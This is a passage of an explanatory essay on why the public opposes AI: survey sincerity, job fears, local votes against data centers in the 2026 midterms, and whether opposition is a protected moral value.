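The disagreement is partly about what payment does. A reward may lead people to report a belief they had been hiding. It may also lead them to think harder, or to give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct while privately believing something else. In that last case, payment makes answers less sincere while appearing to make them more so. Rumors also differ from economic statistics. Many people have no firm idea whether the deficit rose in a given year, and they may guess in a way that flatters their party. Such a guess isn't really a lie, and a small reward is enough to change it.

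No researcher appears to have published a payment test on questions about AI. Earlier findings suggest that most people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI really are worried. But those findings come from questions where party loyalty gave people a reason to cheer for their side, and whether they apply to AI depends on how partisan the issue has become. Payment tests also detect cheerleading through the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, so they would miss a false answer that both were equally tempted to give, such as feigned anger at technology companies.

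Another obstacle is that whether AI is good or bad for society has no correct answer for researchers to reward. They could instead ask related factual questions, such as how much of a state's electricity goes to data centers or whether the number of paralegals has fallen since 2022, and pay half the sample for accuracy. If opponents of AI gave much less gloomy answers when money was at stake, some of the worry in ordinary polls would be insincere. Researchers could also ask respondents to predict next year's unemployment rate among recent graduates, and pay those who came closest once the figure was published. This method can't test the gravest worry in the polls, human extinction, because nobody could be paid for predicting it correctly.

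## Do people with more to lose from AI oppose it more?

If hostility to AI came mainly from self-interest, it would be strongest among people whose work AI can do. Translators and bookkeepers would oppose it more than roofers. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether opinions on public policy follow that pattern, and their disagreement affects how to interpret the newer surveys on AI.

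### The dispute over self-interest

In 1990 the psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the survey evidence and concluded that people's own material interests usually have little effect on their political attitudes. They allowed for exceptions where the stakes were large and obvious, especially in taxes. In 2008 a team of political scientists revisiting a classic study of American voters called this view the scholarly consensus.

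The psychologists Weeden and Kurzban (2017) disagreed in *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*. In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, which summarizes an earlier book, they say only that self-interest is a major influence on opinions, not that nothing else matters. Bryan Caplan was unconvinced, but in *Rejoinder to Weeden* he said it would count against his view if adding variables such as ideology to the regressions shrank the estimated effect of self-interest by less than a quarter.

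The main difficulty is deciding whether to control for ideology. A shop worker might want a higher minimum wage and call herself left-wing. If her low pay made her left-wing, a regression that controls for ideology wrongly attributes an effect of her pay to her ideology. If she got her politics from her parents, leaving ideology out wrongly attributes an effect of her politics to her pay. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a survey taken at one time. Experiments can do better because researchers randomly choose who learns of a threat to their job.

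AI does not obviously fit Sears and Funk's exceptions, because a bookkeeper can only guess whether and when AI will take her job, whereas a homeowner can work out what a tax cut is worth.

### Why an instrumental voter may look past their own job

Researchers call a worry egotropic when it concerns a person's own prospects. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025) note in *Policy interventions for the future of work* that most research on attitudes to technological change has looked only for egotropic worry, not sociotropic worry. But a sociotropic worry, such as Irene's about her town, is also instrumental.

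Ruth's vote on the data center illustrated that someone who votes purely on outcomes in a large electorate, and cares even a little about others, should mostly ignore her own stake. If bookkeepers are no more hostile to AI than roofers, that is evidence against selfish motives but hardly any evidence against instrumental ones. Evidence against instrumental motives would be hostility unrelated to any consequences people expect, for themselves or for others.

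### Does exposure bring fear?

Economists measure an occupation's exposure to AI by judging which of its tasks a language model could help a worker finish in half the time without loss of quality. On such measures, engineers and financial staff are highly exposed, and manual workers are not.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They asked workers to estimate the percent chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Workers in the more exposed occupations said 21%, and those in the less exposed ones said 16%. The gap is modest, and knowing a person's occupation would not help much in guessing how afraid they are.

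Using AI at work predicted fear better. Users put the risk at 25% and non-users at 18%. Among users, fear was 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours of use a week, even within the same broad occupation. Nearly half of the less fearful users had AI help them write, compared with a third of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics or designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do the central part of their job conclude that it could replace them. But employers who plan to cut staff may also push them to use AI, in which case the threat would come before the use.

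Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, found that 10% of British workers expected to win from AI in their own work and 24% expected to lose. These expectations partly matched experts' scores of how exposed jobs are to AI, but education, sex, age and sector also mattered. Workers who expected to win and those who expected to lose supported redistribution about equally, which doesn't fit well with a simple account in which losers demand compensation and winners resist paying for it.

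### Does fear bring opposition?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI did not differ significantly between occupations, but it rose with age, education and income. They conclude that concern about jobs is widespread and not confined to the groups most at risk.

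That may be right, but the problem with the shop worker example applies here too. Their regression controls for how risky people think AI is. If working as a bookkeeper makes someone see AI as a risk, the regression attributes the effect to perceived risk, and occupation appears not to matter. The income result is hard to interpret for another reason. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, close to half of workers earning over $200,000 used generative AI at work, compared with about a fifth of those earning under $50,000, so high earners have both more to gain and more to fear.

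Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The gap was wider among people who expected AI to affect them personally, and narrower among educated, well-paid managers and professionals. So a well-off professional may want rules for AI without wanting them to slow it much, as one would expect of somebody who hopes to profit from it. But the experiment did not randomize people's stakes, and "affected" can mean helped as well as harmed. People who were already alarmed about AI may simply be more likely to say that it will affect them.

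In November 2023 Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. They asked about prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether AI would help workers or replace them. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by patterns in their answers. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four groups: Complementers, who see AI as a tool that makes workers better; Substituters, who expect it to replace them; Skeptics, who doubt it will do much; and people who are unsure. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which reports the results, finds that people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

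This pattern looks instrumental. People who expect AI to take jobs want to slow it, while those who expect it to help workers support training. But Magistro also reports that Substituters are more likely to support restrictions on immigration, which would not stop AI from replacing workers. Perhaps Substituters want fewer rivals for the jobs that remain, or perhaps a general wish to protect the existing order produces both the pessimistic forecast and the policy preferences. The survey did not vary people's beliefs, so it can't show whether the beliefs or the policy preferences came first, and a person who dislikes AI for other reasons may pick forecasts to match. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, notes that the beliefs also line up with party and may shift as people get used to the technology.

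The policies people support are slightly better evidence of an instrumental motive. Among the 1,035 Australians whom Churchill and colleagues surveyed, those who expected technology to replace jobs supported training, a basic income and taxes on technology companies, but not limits on working hours. Training was the most popular remedy among all respondents. Northeastern University reports a similar preference among 6,000 Americans and Canadians, across party lines. Supporting retraining doesn't criticize anyone, so someone who mainly wanted to denounce AI companies would get little out of it.

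### What happens when researchers change the stakes

The first experiments found little sign of self-interest. In work first circulated in 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the threat of automation. According to *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2024), some of the information was general and some concerned the respondent's own job. The information changed what people believed about the risk but not which policies they wanted. However, Zhang asked mainly about welfare, immigration and trade, and workers can believe that a machine threatens their jobs without wanting higher benefits. When Aina Gallego and colleagues gave people in Spain information about technological risks, support for slowing technological change rose, but support for compensation did not.

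Reading about a risk is also a weak way to experience it. Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. They interpret this as evidence of egotropic worry. So Zhang's result does not settle whether people with more to lose oppose AI more. People who feel threatened may want to restrict AI without wanting the welfare policies that earlier researchers asked about.

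In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

On average, using ChatGPT did not change people's estimates of the risk to their own jobs. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They also became more supportive of government training programs. Haslberger and colleagues offer a sociotropic explanation, in which people who had used ChatGPT felt safe themselves but thought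 others would need help. They did not test this directly. The effect on job fears also differed by education. Among people without a university degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone better with technology rose from 6% to 14%, while among graduates it fell slightly.

These results seem to contradict Hartley and colleagues, who found more fear among heavier users. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Haslberger and colleagues gave people writing and reading tasks, and in the American survey writing was the use most typical of workers who were not afraid. Spending half an hour on an email with AI is also very different from spending months watching it write the code one was hired to write. The sample consisted of early users, most of whom used ChatGPT rarely. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, Haslberger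 expects that personal worry may grow as companies adopt the technology.

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment in which 932 people in Chile, China, Germany, India and the United Kingdom compared pairs of algorithms and chose which one the government should prohibit. The algorithms differed at random in seven ways, including how many jobs they would destroy or create, whether they discriminated, whether they collected data without consent and whether anyone could explain their decisions. Both the economic and the ethical features had strong effects, so in this experiment people cared about jobs even when they also had to weigh discrimination and privacy. But the most severe job risk threatened "the respondent and others like the respondent", so the experiment can't separate self-interest from loyalty to similar workers. And because respondents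 had to ban one algorithm in each pair, their choices don't show whether they would have banned either.

Just before the 2024 US election, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test how politicians' statements about AI affect public opinion. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and a control group read nothing. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to give job losses as a reason, but it did not significantly change how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs. The researchers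 therefore describe the concern as sociotropic, meaning that it is about society as a whole.

The 6.7-point effect is small, though it roughly doubled among people who read the statement attentively. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no difference between those who had read a statement and those who had not.

The researchers also offered people petitions on Change.org. In the control group 45% said they were willing to sign one, but only around 3% of the whole sample went to the website and signed. This is roughly what the low-cost theory would predict, since signing takes a minute or two and requires giving a name. But those who didn't sign may equally have thought that one signature would change nothing. The pessimistic statement left willingness to sign unchanged, and the other two reduced it by about 3 points. So a politician who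 warned about jobs won some agreement but no more action. However, the politician had no party, and AI mattered less to voters in 2024 than it does now, so a real campaign might do better or divide people more.

### Why young adults soured

Views of AI have worsened most among adults under 30. Gallup found that the share of them who expect AI to reduce American jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share who expect it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Over the same year, the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

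Young people have some reason to worry. Hartley and colleagues found no significant change in job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT. In occupations where they expected AI use to be ten percentage points higher, their best estimate was 2.7% fewer postings, and they could rule out a fall of more than about 8%. When they measured exposure by how people actually use AI, the estimated fall was a significant 11%, but they distrust that figure because struggling firms may adopt AI to save money. Their data cover workers of all ages, however, and layoffs don't include people who were never hired. Other economists have found losses concentrated among beginners. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

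Even if AI caused that entire gap, personal loss would not explain why the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026. Suppose a third of people in their early twenties would normally work in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall would then affect about six in every hundred people that age, and some of the six would have found other work. Their experience could also change their friends' opinions, but the effect would have to spread widely to produce a 20-point rise. The timing doesn't fit well either. According to the Stanford study, young workers began to fall behind soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but young people's opinion of AI got no worse between 2023 and 2024.

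Expected loss fits young people's hostility to AI better than current loss does. A 22-year-old has forty years of work ahead and has often just paid for a degree. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion*, argues that young people's expectations shape their politics before anything material has changed. He says students see a good job as the reward for effort, so worse prospects make them feel cheated as well as insecure. If he is right, part of their hostility is a moral grievance that better job figures would not remove, at least not quickly.

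Young adults' forecasts about jobs don't explain why they are more hostile to AI than older adults. Among young adults, 75% expect fewer jobs, slightly below the 79% of all adults who do, so they have only caught up on this question. Yet they are more likely than adults as a whole to say that AI does more harm than good. Adults aged 45 to 59 also became nine points more likely to expect job losses over the same year, but their general view of AI worsened less. The same forecast may matter more to people at the start of a career.

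News coverage is the hardest explanation to test. Few people can observe the national labor market directly, so a sociotropic forecast has to come largely from the news, social media or friends. Stories about AI and entry-level work could have alarmed young people who had lost nothing. Yet the effect of Battiston and colleagues' statements wore off within two months, so a lasting change would need steady repetition, and older people saw much of the same news. Nobody has followed the same young people long enough to see whether a failed job search, a fear of one or a series of headlines came before their views changed. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, no long-run data on these attitudes exist yet, and Magistro is preparing four surveys over 18 months to begin collecting them.

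### Hostility without a job at stake

A person's own job explains only a small part of hostility to AI. Workers in different occupations differ by about five points in how much they fear for their jobs, and hardly at all in whether they want regulation. People's expectations about how AI will affect everyone explain more, and the experiments show that changing those expectations can change what people want. But these changes are only a few points, much smaller than the initial majorities. After reading a politician's optimistic account of AI and employment, about six in ten of Battiston and colleagues' respondents still wanted the government to step in. One short statement may be too weak to change firm expectations, or people may want intervention for reasons other than jobs.

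Age is the clearest sign that support for regulation doesn't come only from people worried about their own jobs. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, support rises with age, so it is strong among retired people, who have no job to lose. Many of them may worry about AI's consequences for privacy, safety or their grandchildren's work. Others may object to the machine itself, as Tomas the organist does. Questions about employment can't separate the two groups.

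These studies also don't cover stakes that people can see and count. People can only guess how AI will affect their careers, but a data center next door can mean higher monthly electricity bills. Those bills are much closer to the taxes that Sears and Funk treated as the exception.

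## What are people voting against when they vote against a data center?

A data center is a large building full of computers that store data and run software, including the AI models behind chatbots. Technology companies are racing to build more, and towns across the United States are fighting over whether to allow them. These fights are a better test of people's motives than most polls about AI, because a data center has drawbacks that neighbors can name and some towns vote on whether to have one. On November 3, 2026, dozens of communities held real versions of Ruth and Carl's imaginary vote.

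### The reasons opponents give

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

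Most poll questions about AI offer a list of harms, but in April Gallup let people explain their view of data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share about economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opponents worried about AI itself. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports similar answers from an August survey by four University of Massachusetts researchers, in which 65% of 1,000 adults opposed a local data center, with 28% raising the environment and 15% quality of life.

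Most people named a consequence even though they didn't have to, which makes these answers better evidence of instrumental motives than a ticked box. But Tomas the organist might also mention water if an interviewer asked for a reason, because it sounds more respectable than disgust. Gallup's breakdowns allow a partial check. Among people who worry about energy supplies and prices, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of people who don't, so fear of higher bills explains little about who is opposed. The gap was larger for worry about the environment (78% compared with 52%), though that worry could reflect either an expectation of harm to the local river or a general loyalty to the environmental cause.

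Opposition has also grown quickly. In September 2025, a poll for the news site Heatmap found the public evenly split, with 44% in favor (Brookings, 2026). By August 2026, three quarters of registered voters told Heatmap's pollster they would oppose a data center near them (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). Growing dislike of AI can't explain much of this, because general views of AI held steady between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys while local opposition rose 12 points, to 61%.

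### Are the local costs real?

Fortune (2026) reported in May that data centers use about 4.4% of US electricity, up from 1.9% some years earlier, and that they consumed 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. By 2030, AI could need as much water as 6 to 10 million Americans use at home. That is 2% or 3% of the population, but each data center draws on one local supply.

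*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. It also cites a Consumer Reports finding that about 80% of people who have lived in the same home for three years say their bill has risen, though this doesn't prove that data centers are the cause. A local ban is a poor defense against higher bills because utilities usually charge the same rates across a large area, so a data center in the next town can raise a resident's bill about as much as one at the end of the street. A ban does keep out noise, traffic and the building itself, so a resident who weighed outcomes carefully would vote mainly on those.

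The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans that the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere designed in November 2025. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. About half of that gap disappeared once Ansolabehere accounted for people's other expectations, including those about pollution, jobs and growth. Expected effects on their community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. This result is partly circular, however, because someone who opposes a data center for any reason will probably also say that it would make the town a worse place to live.

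Living near an existing or planned data center made little difference to people's views in a Pew survey that Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes. If data centers did their neighbors serious harm, we might expect those neighbors to be the most hostile. Axios also reports a poll in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, though Fortune (2026) noted in June that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. Many people evidently live near a data center without noticing it.

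The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* concludes from similar facts that the opposition rests mostly on misinformation and social panic. It cites Loudoun County, Virginia, which had the biggest concentration of data centers before the AI boom and is one of the wealthiest counties in the country. But data centers may have gone there partly because it was already a good place to build, and the older ones were generally smaller than those now proposed. Five miles is also too far to hear a cooling fan, so the Pew result isn't evidence about the people next door. Even a small harm can justify a no vote if the benefit is smaller, and Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* (2026) calls the opposition predictable because neighbors seem to gain so little.

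A better test is to ask the same people about data centers at different distances. Lundry reports that Stockton University did this with New Jersey voters. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. So at least a quarter of these voters opposed a data center in their own town but not data centers in general. Tomas would not fit that pattern, because the insult he sees to church organists doesn't depend on where the data center is. Someone who expects noise or traffic would. The 40% opposed even nationally could include people with either motive. Change Research (2026) also found that support fell as the hypothetical building got closer.

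### The building or the industry?

Researchers disagree about whether data centers are a special case. Ansolabehere asked about data centers and three other kinds of project, and scored the answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants (0.37) but below car factories (0.57) and online retailers' warehouses (0.61). He concluded that people judge data centers the way they judge any big industrial project, by weighing burdens and benefits.

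The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It used a randomized survey experiment to compare data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The report says the results suggest that people judge the other three on their own merits, but treat a proposed data center as a question about the whole AI industry.

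Both may have been right at the time. Ansolabehere did his survey when opinion was still balanced, and by the following summer data centers were in the news as a symbol of AI. The institute's finding would also explain why data centers are less welcome than nuclear plants, though a simpler explanation is that nuclear plants produce electricity and data centers use it.

Judging the industry can still be instrumental. For a resident deciding whether to believe a developer's promise of quiet fans and recycled water, the industry's reputation is relevant evidence. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that in October, 71% of Americans said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when they develop data centers. Such distrust would make people more hostile to a data center than to a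 warehouse with the same fans.

In another survey, people rated ten kinds of development and liked data centers least. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that 49% would rather leave nearby land undeveloped even if a data center were its only viable use. The question ruled out competing uses for the land, but respondents could still have been objecting to noise and water use, which leaving the land empty would avoid. To test for consequence insensitivity, a pollster would have to describe a silent data center that generated its own power and cooled itself without the town's water, and ask who still objected.

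### The votes of November 3

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local contests about data centers on November 3. The side against development won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Thirty-two of the contests were binding, and the other nine recorded voters' opinion without changing any rule.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
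|---|---|---|
| Binding: full or partial ban | 17 | All passed |
| Binding: six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Binding: zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Binding: rezoning, land use or a village's terms with a developer | 6 | All failed |
| Binding: review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |
| Non-binding: statement against data centers | 2 | Both passed |
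| Non-binding: statement in favor of data centers | 7 | All failed |

If much of the hostility is expressive, the low-cost theory predicts that non-binding measures will attract more of it than binding ones. In Lundry's count of 47 measures, which includes more of the moratoriums in Maine, the side against data centers averaged 81% in the ten advisory votes and about 71% in the other 37 measures.

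Most of that ten-point gap probably comes from differences in what the measures proposed, though its size is about what the theory's supporters would hope for. Rules that never mention data centers averaged 51%, and bans that applied only above a certain size averaged 71%. Blanket bans averaged 78%, and votes on specific projects averaged 79%. So people who could stop an actual project voted nearly the same way as people who could only state an opinion. The theory's supporters could reply that a single vote hardly matters in a binding contest either, especially when the results are this lopsided.

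The votes do show that most people who tell pollsters they oppose data centers mean it. Across Lundry's 47 measures and roughly 260,000 votes, the side against data centers took 73%, close to the 76% of voters who told NBC's exit poll that they opposed one in their community. Expressive responding would have made the polls look more hostile than the secret ballots. (The comparison is imperfect, because towns that hold such votes are often towns where opponents have already organized.)

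Turnout is less informative than it looks because the votes took place alongside elections for Congress and governor, so marking one more box took almost no effort. Getting a measure onto the ballot takes more. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. Lundry writes that the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, yet about 80% voted to overturn the rezonings. In Ashville, Ohio, where the village still had a deal with a developer, the result was also about 80%.

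Wilmington residents who cared only about outcomes still had good reason to vote against the rezonings, even though the vote could look like a way to make a point after the danger had passed. The rezonings would otherwise have stayed in force, and another company could have used them.

Some of the anger seems to be about who gets to decide. In a national TrueDot survey, 28% said that feeling politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, and 23% cited the data centers themselves. Yet the measures to give residents more say were the least popular. A rule in Grove City, Ohio, that requires a public vote on large developments passed with 55%. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, zoning was the only way for the township to get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant, and it passed with 53% of 627 ballots. Harwood rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a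 public hearing, by about 75% of 430 votes. If people mainly wanted a voice, these measures should have done better. Perhaps some voters didn't realize that the rules covered data centers, and many rural landowners dislike zoning itself.

Sprigg Township is also where a single vote was most likely to decide the result. The measure would have failed if about twenty people had switched sides. By the rough rule used for Ruth's town, a resident who expected an even split had about a 1 in 80 chance of casting the deciding vote. The margin was narrowest where a vote cast to take a stand was most likely to affect the outcome, as the low-cost theory predicts, but one township with an unusual measure is weak evidence.

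### One percent or more than half?

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Four days later, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that 1% of people named AI as what had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on.

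Both figures can be right because they come from different questions. The exit polls asked voters to rate each issue separately, so a voter could call any number of them a major factor. In NBC's exit poll, which Lundry summarizes, 56% rated AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but 90% did so for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. Those figures add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. When people can choose only one issue, the shares can't add up to more than 100%. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues.

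| What the pollster asked people to do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | NBC exit poll | 56% crucial or major, including 23% crucial |
| Rate AI data centers as a factor in their vote | AP Voter Poll | About 25% crucial |
| Say how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced them | TrueDot, half the sample | 57% a lot or some |
| First say whether those positions influenced them at all | TrueDot, other half | 33% influenced |
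| Pick five priorities for the president and Congress | Navigator, October | 21% picked AI |
| Name the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot | 3% data centers |
| Say what drove their vote | Cygnal | 1% AI |

Issues also overlap. Suppose Ruth worries about her power bill and blames a data center for it. If she has to name one issue, she will probably say the cost of living, but if someone asks her about data centers, she will truthfully call them a major factor.

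Answers can change with a question's wording even when its subject stays the same. TrueDot split its 1,952 respondents at random. One half was asked how much data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% reported some influence. The other half was first asked whether data centers had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. Lundry infers that many people will say an issue influenced them unless they have an easy way to say it didn't. OpenAI, which builds data centers and would like them to matter less in elections, paid for the survey, but random assignment makes the gap hard to dismiss. The 33% may also be too low, because some people say no to a filter question to avoid a follow-up. If NBC's 56% is inflated in the same proportion, about a third of voters gave data centers real weight.

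The results for candidates are harder to interpret. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after running ads that called his opponent the face of data centers in the state. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), those who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set them apart. In the CBS exit poll that Lundry also cites, 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, but most Republicans still voted for their party.

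This mix of strong opinion and low salience explains why the local measures did so well. A Republican who wants to punish a Republican senator over data centers has to give up everything else that comes with having a Republican senator. In a ballot measure, the same person can vote against the data center and give up only whatever benefits it would have brought.

### The one part of AI that residents can veto

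Buchanan also described focus groups in which people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". "Soulless" sounds expressive, as though people were objecting to what the buildings stand for. "Nobody actually works" is a practical complaint that a data center takes up a lot of land and offers few jobs. When Buchanan's team explained that data centers help to run GPS navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centers were needed. This is a reasonable question about benefits and drawbacks, and telling people more about what existing data centers do would not answer it. Some participants also wondered whether data centers would expand surveillance, which is a worry about consequences even if it is mistaken. These are one pollster's recollections, so they can show what some people think but not how common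 those views are.

At the same webinar Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, warned against dismissing objections about bills, water and the environment as irrational, but argued that broader anxieties about AI shape how people see the buildings. That seems right on the evidence here. He also said that the places that passed restrictions did not differ much by party in their votes. But party matters in some settings. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which people's views shifted when the question linked a project to President Trump, as one would expect if identity motives play some part.

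Lundry explains the landslides by pointing out that a data center is the part of rising living costs that people can see and vote against. It is also the part of AI they can see and vote against. A clerk who fears for her job can't vote on whether her employer buys a chatbot, and no town can vote on how fast OpenAI develops its next model, but a town can refuse a building permit. So anyone with a grievance about AI, whatever it is, has an incentive to use the only veto available.

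Blocking a data center spares a town the noise but does little to slow down AI, because the company can build elsewhere. If every town refused, the effect would be large. More than 530 counties and towns have now restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange, and the National Security Institute estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked over $100 billion in projects. City Journal, which favors rapid adoption of AI, warns that such "local vetoes" could hold back its use across the economy. Someone who votes against a data center to slow down AI may therefore be contributing to a large effect, as someone who buys a smaller car for the sake of the climate does.

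The ballot results can't separate these voters from people who only want to tell the technology companies what they think of them. In principle, offers of money could. A resident with an instrumental motive would accept a large enough payment, such as a rebate that covers the higher bills and the nuisance, while a resident who objects on moral grounds may refuse any sum. The National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults to name the price of their support, and describes that support as costly and scarce. But people who expect serious harm will also ask for a lot, so a high price fits both motives. The November ballot measure closest to such a bargain was in Perry, Ohio, and requires developers of very large data centers to post a bond before they can get a tax break. It passed with 87%, but people who wanted no data center at all also had good reason to vote for it.

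## Is opposition to AI a moral conviction that evidence would not change?

Some people would refuse any sum of money to accept a data center next door. Psychologists say such people hold a protected value, one they won't trade for anything else, least of all money. People commonly hold protected values about forests, endangered species and human lives. Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed in *Protected Values* that these values come from rules about actions, so people who hold them care about what they take part in as well as what results.

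Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of shares in a company that destroys forests. People who treat forests as a protected value tend to say they should not buy the shares, even if buying them would affect neither the share price nor what anyone does to the trees. Anything these people gain comes from the refusal itself, so their motive is expressive and has moral content, like Tomas's.

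If many opponents of AI hold a moral conviction that evidence would not change, neither better job figures nor safer models will change their minds. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's question about whether creating AI is wrong didn't establish how many opponents hold such a conviction, but psychologists have more precise ways of asking.

### Three signs of a protected value

The first sign is consequence insensitivity, which distinguishes Tomas from Irene. The second is quantity insensitivity, which means thinking a small violation is as wrong as a large one. The third is universalism, which means applying the rule to everybody, including people whose own culture permits the act. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted statements from Baron and Spranca to test for all three. Respondents first agreed or disagreed with "I do not oppose this,"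 where "this" meant genetically engineering plants and animals. They then responded to three more statements, shown in the table with AI art as the example.

| Sign | What the respondent agrees with | The same view of AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence insensitivity | The law should forbid it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it" | Ban it even if human artists would earn more with it around |
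| Quantity insensitivity | Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much, since "the amount doesn't matter" | One AI picture in a gallery is as bad as two |
| Universalism | It is "wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong" | It is wrong even where every artist welcomes it |

Scott et al. classed opponents as absolute if they agreed with the first statement in the table. Of 803 Americans who gave consistent answers in the summer of 2013, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of those opponents, or 46% of the sample, were absolute. Another 56 people said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be illegal whatever the benefits. They had already passed two attention checks, so the statements seem easy to misread.

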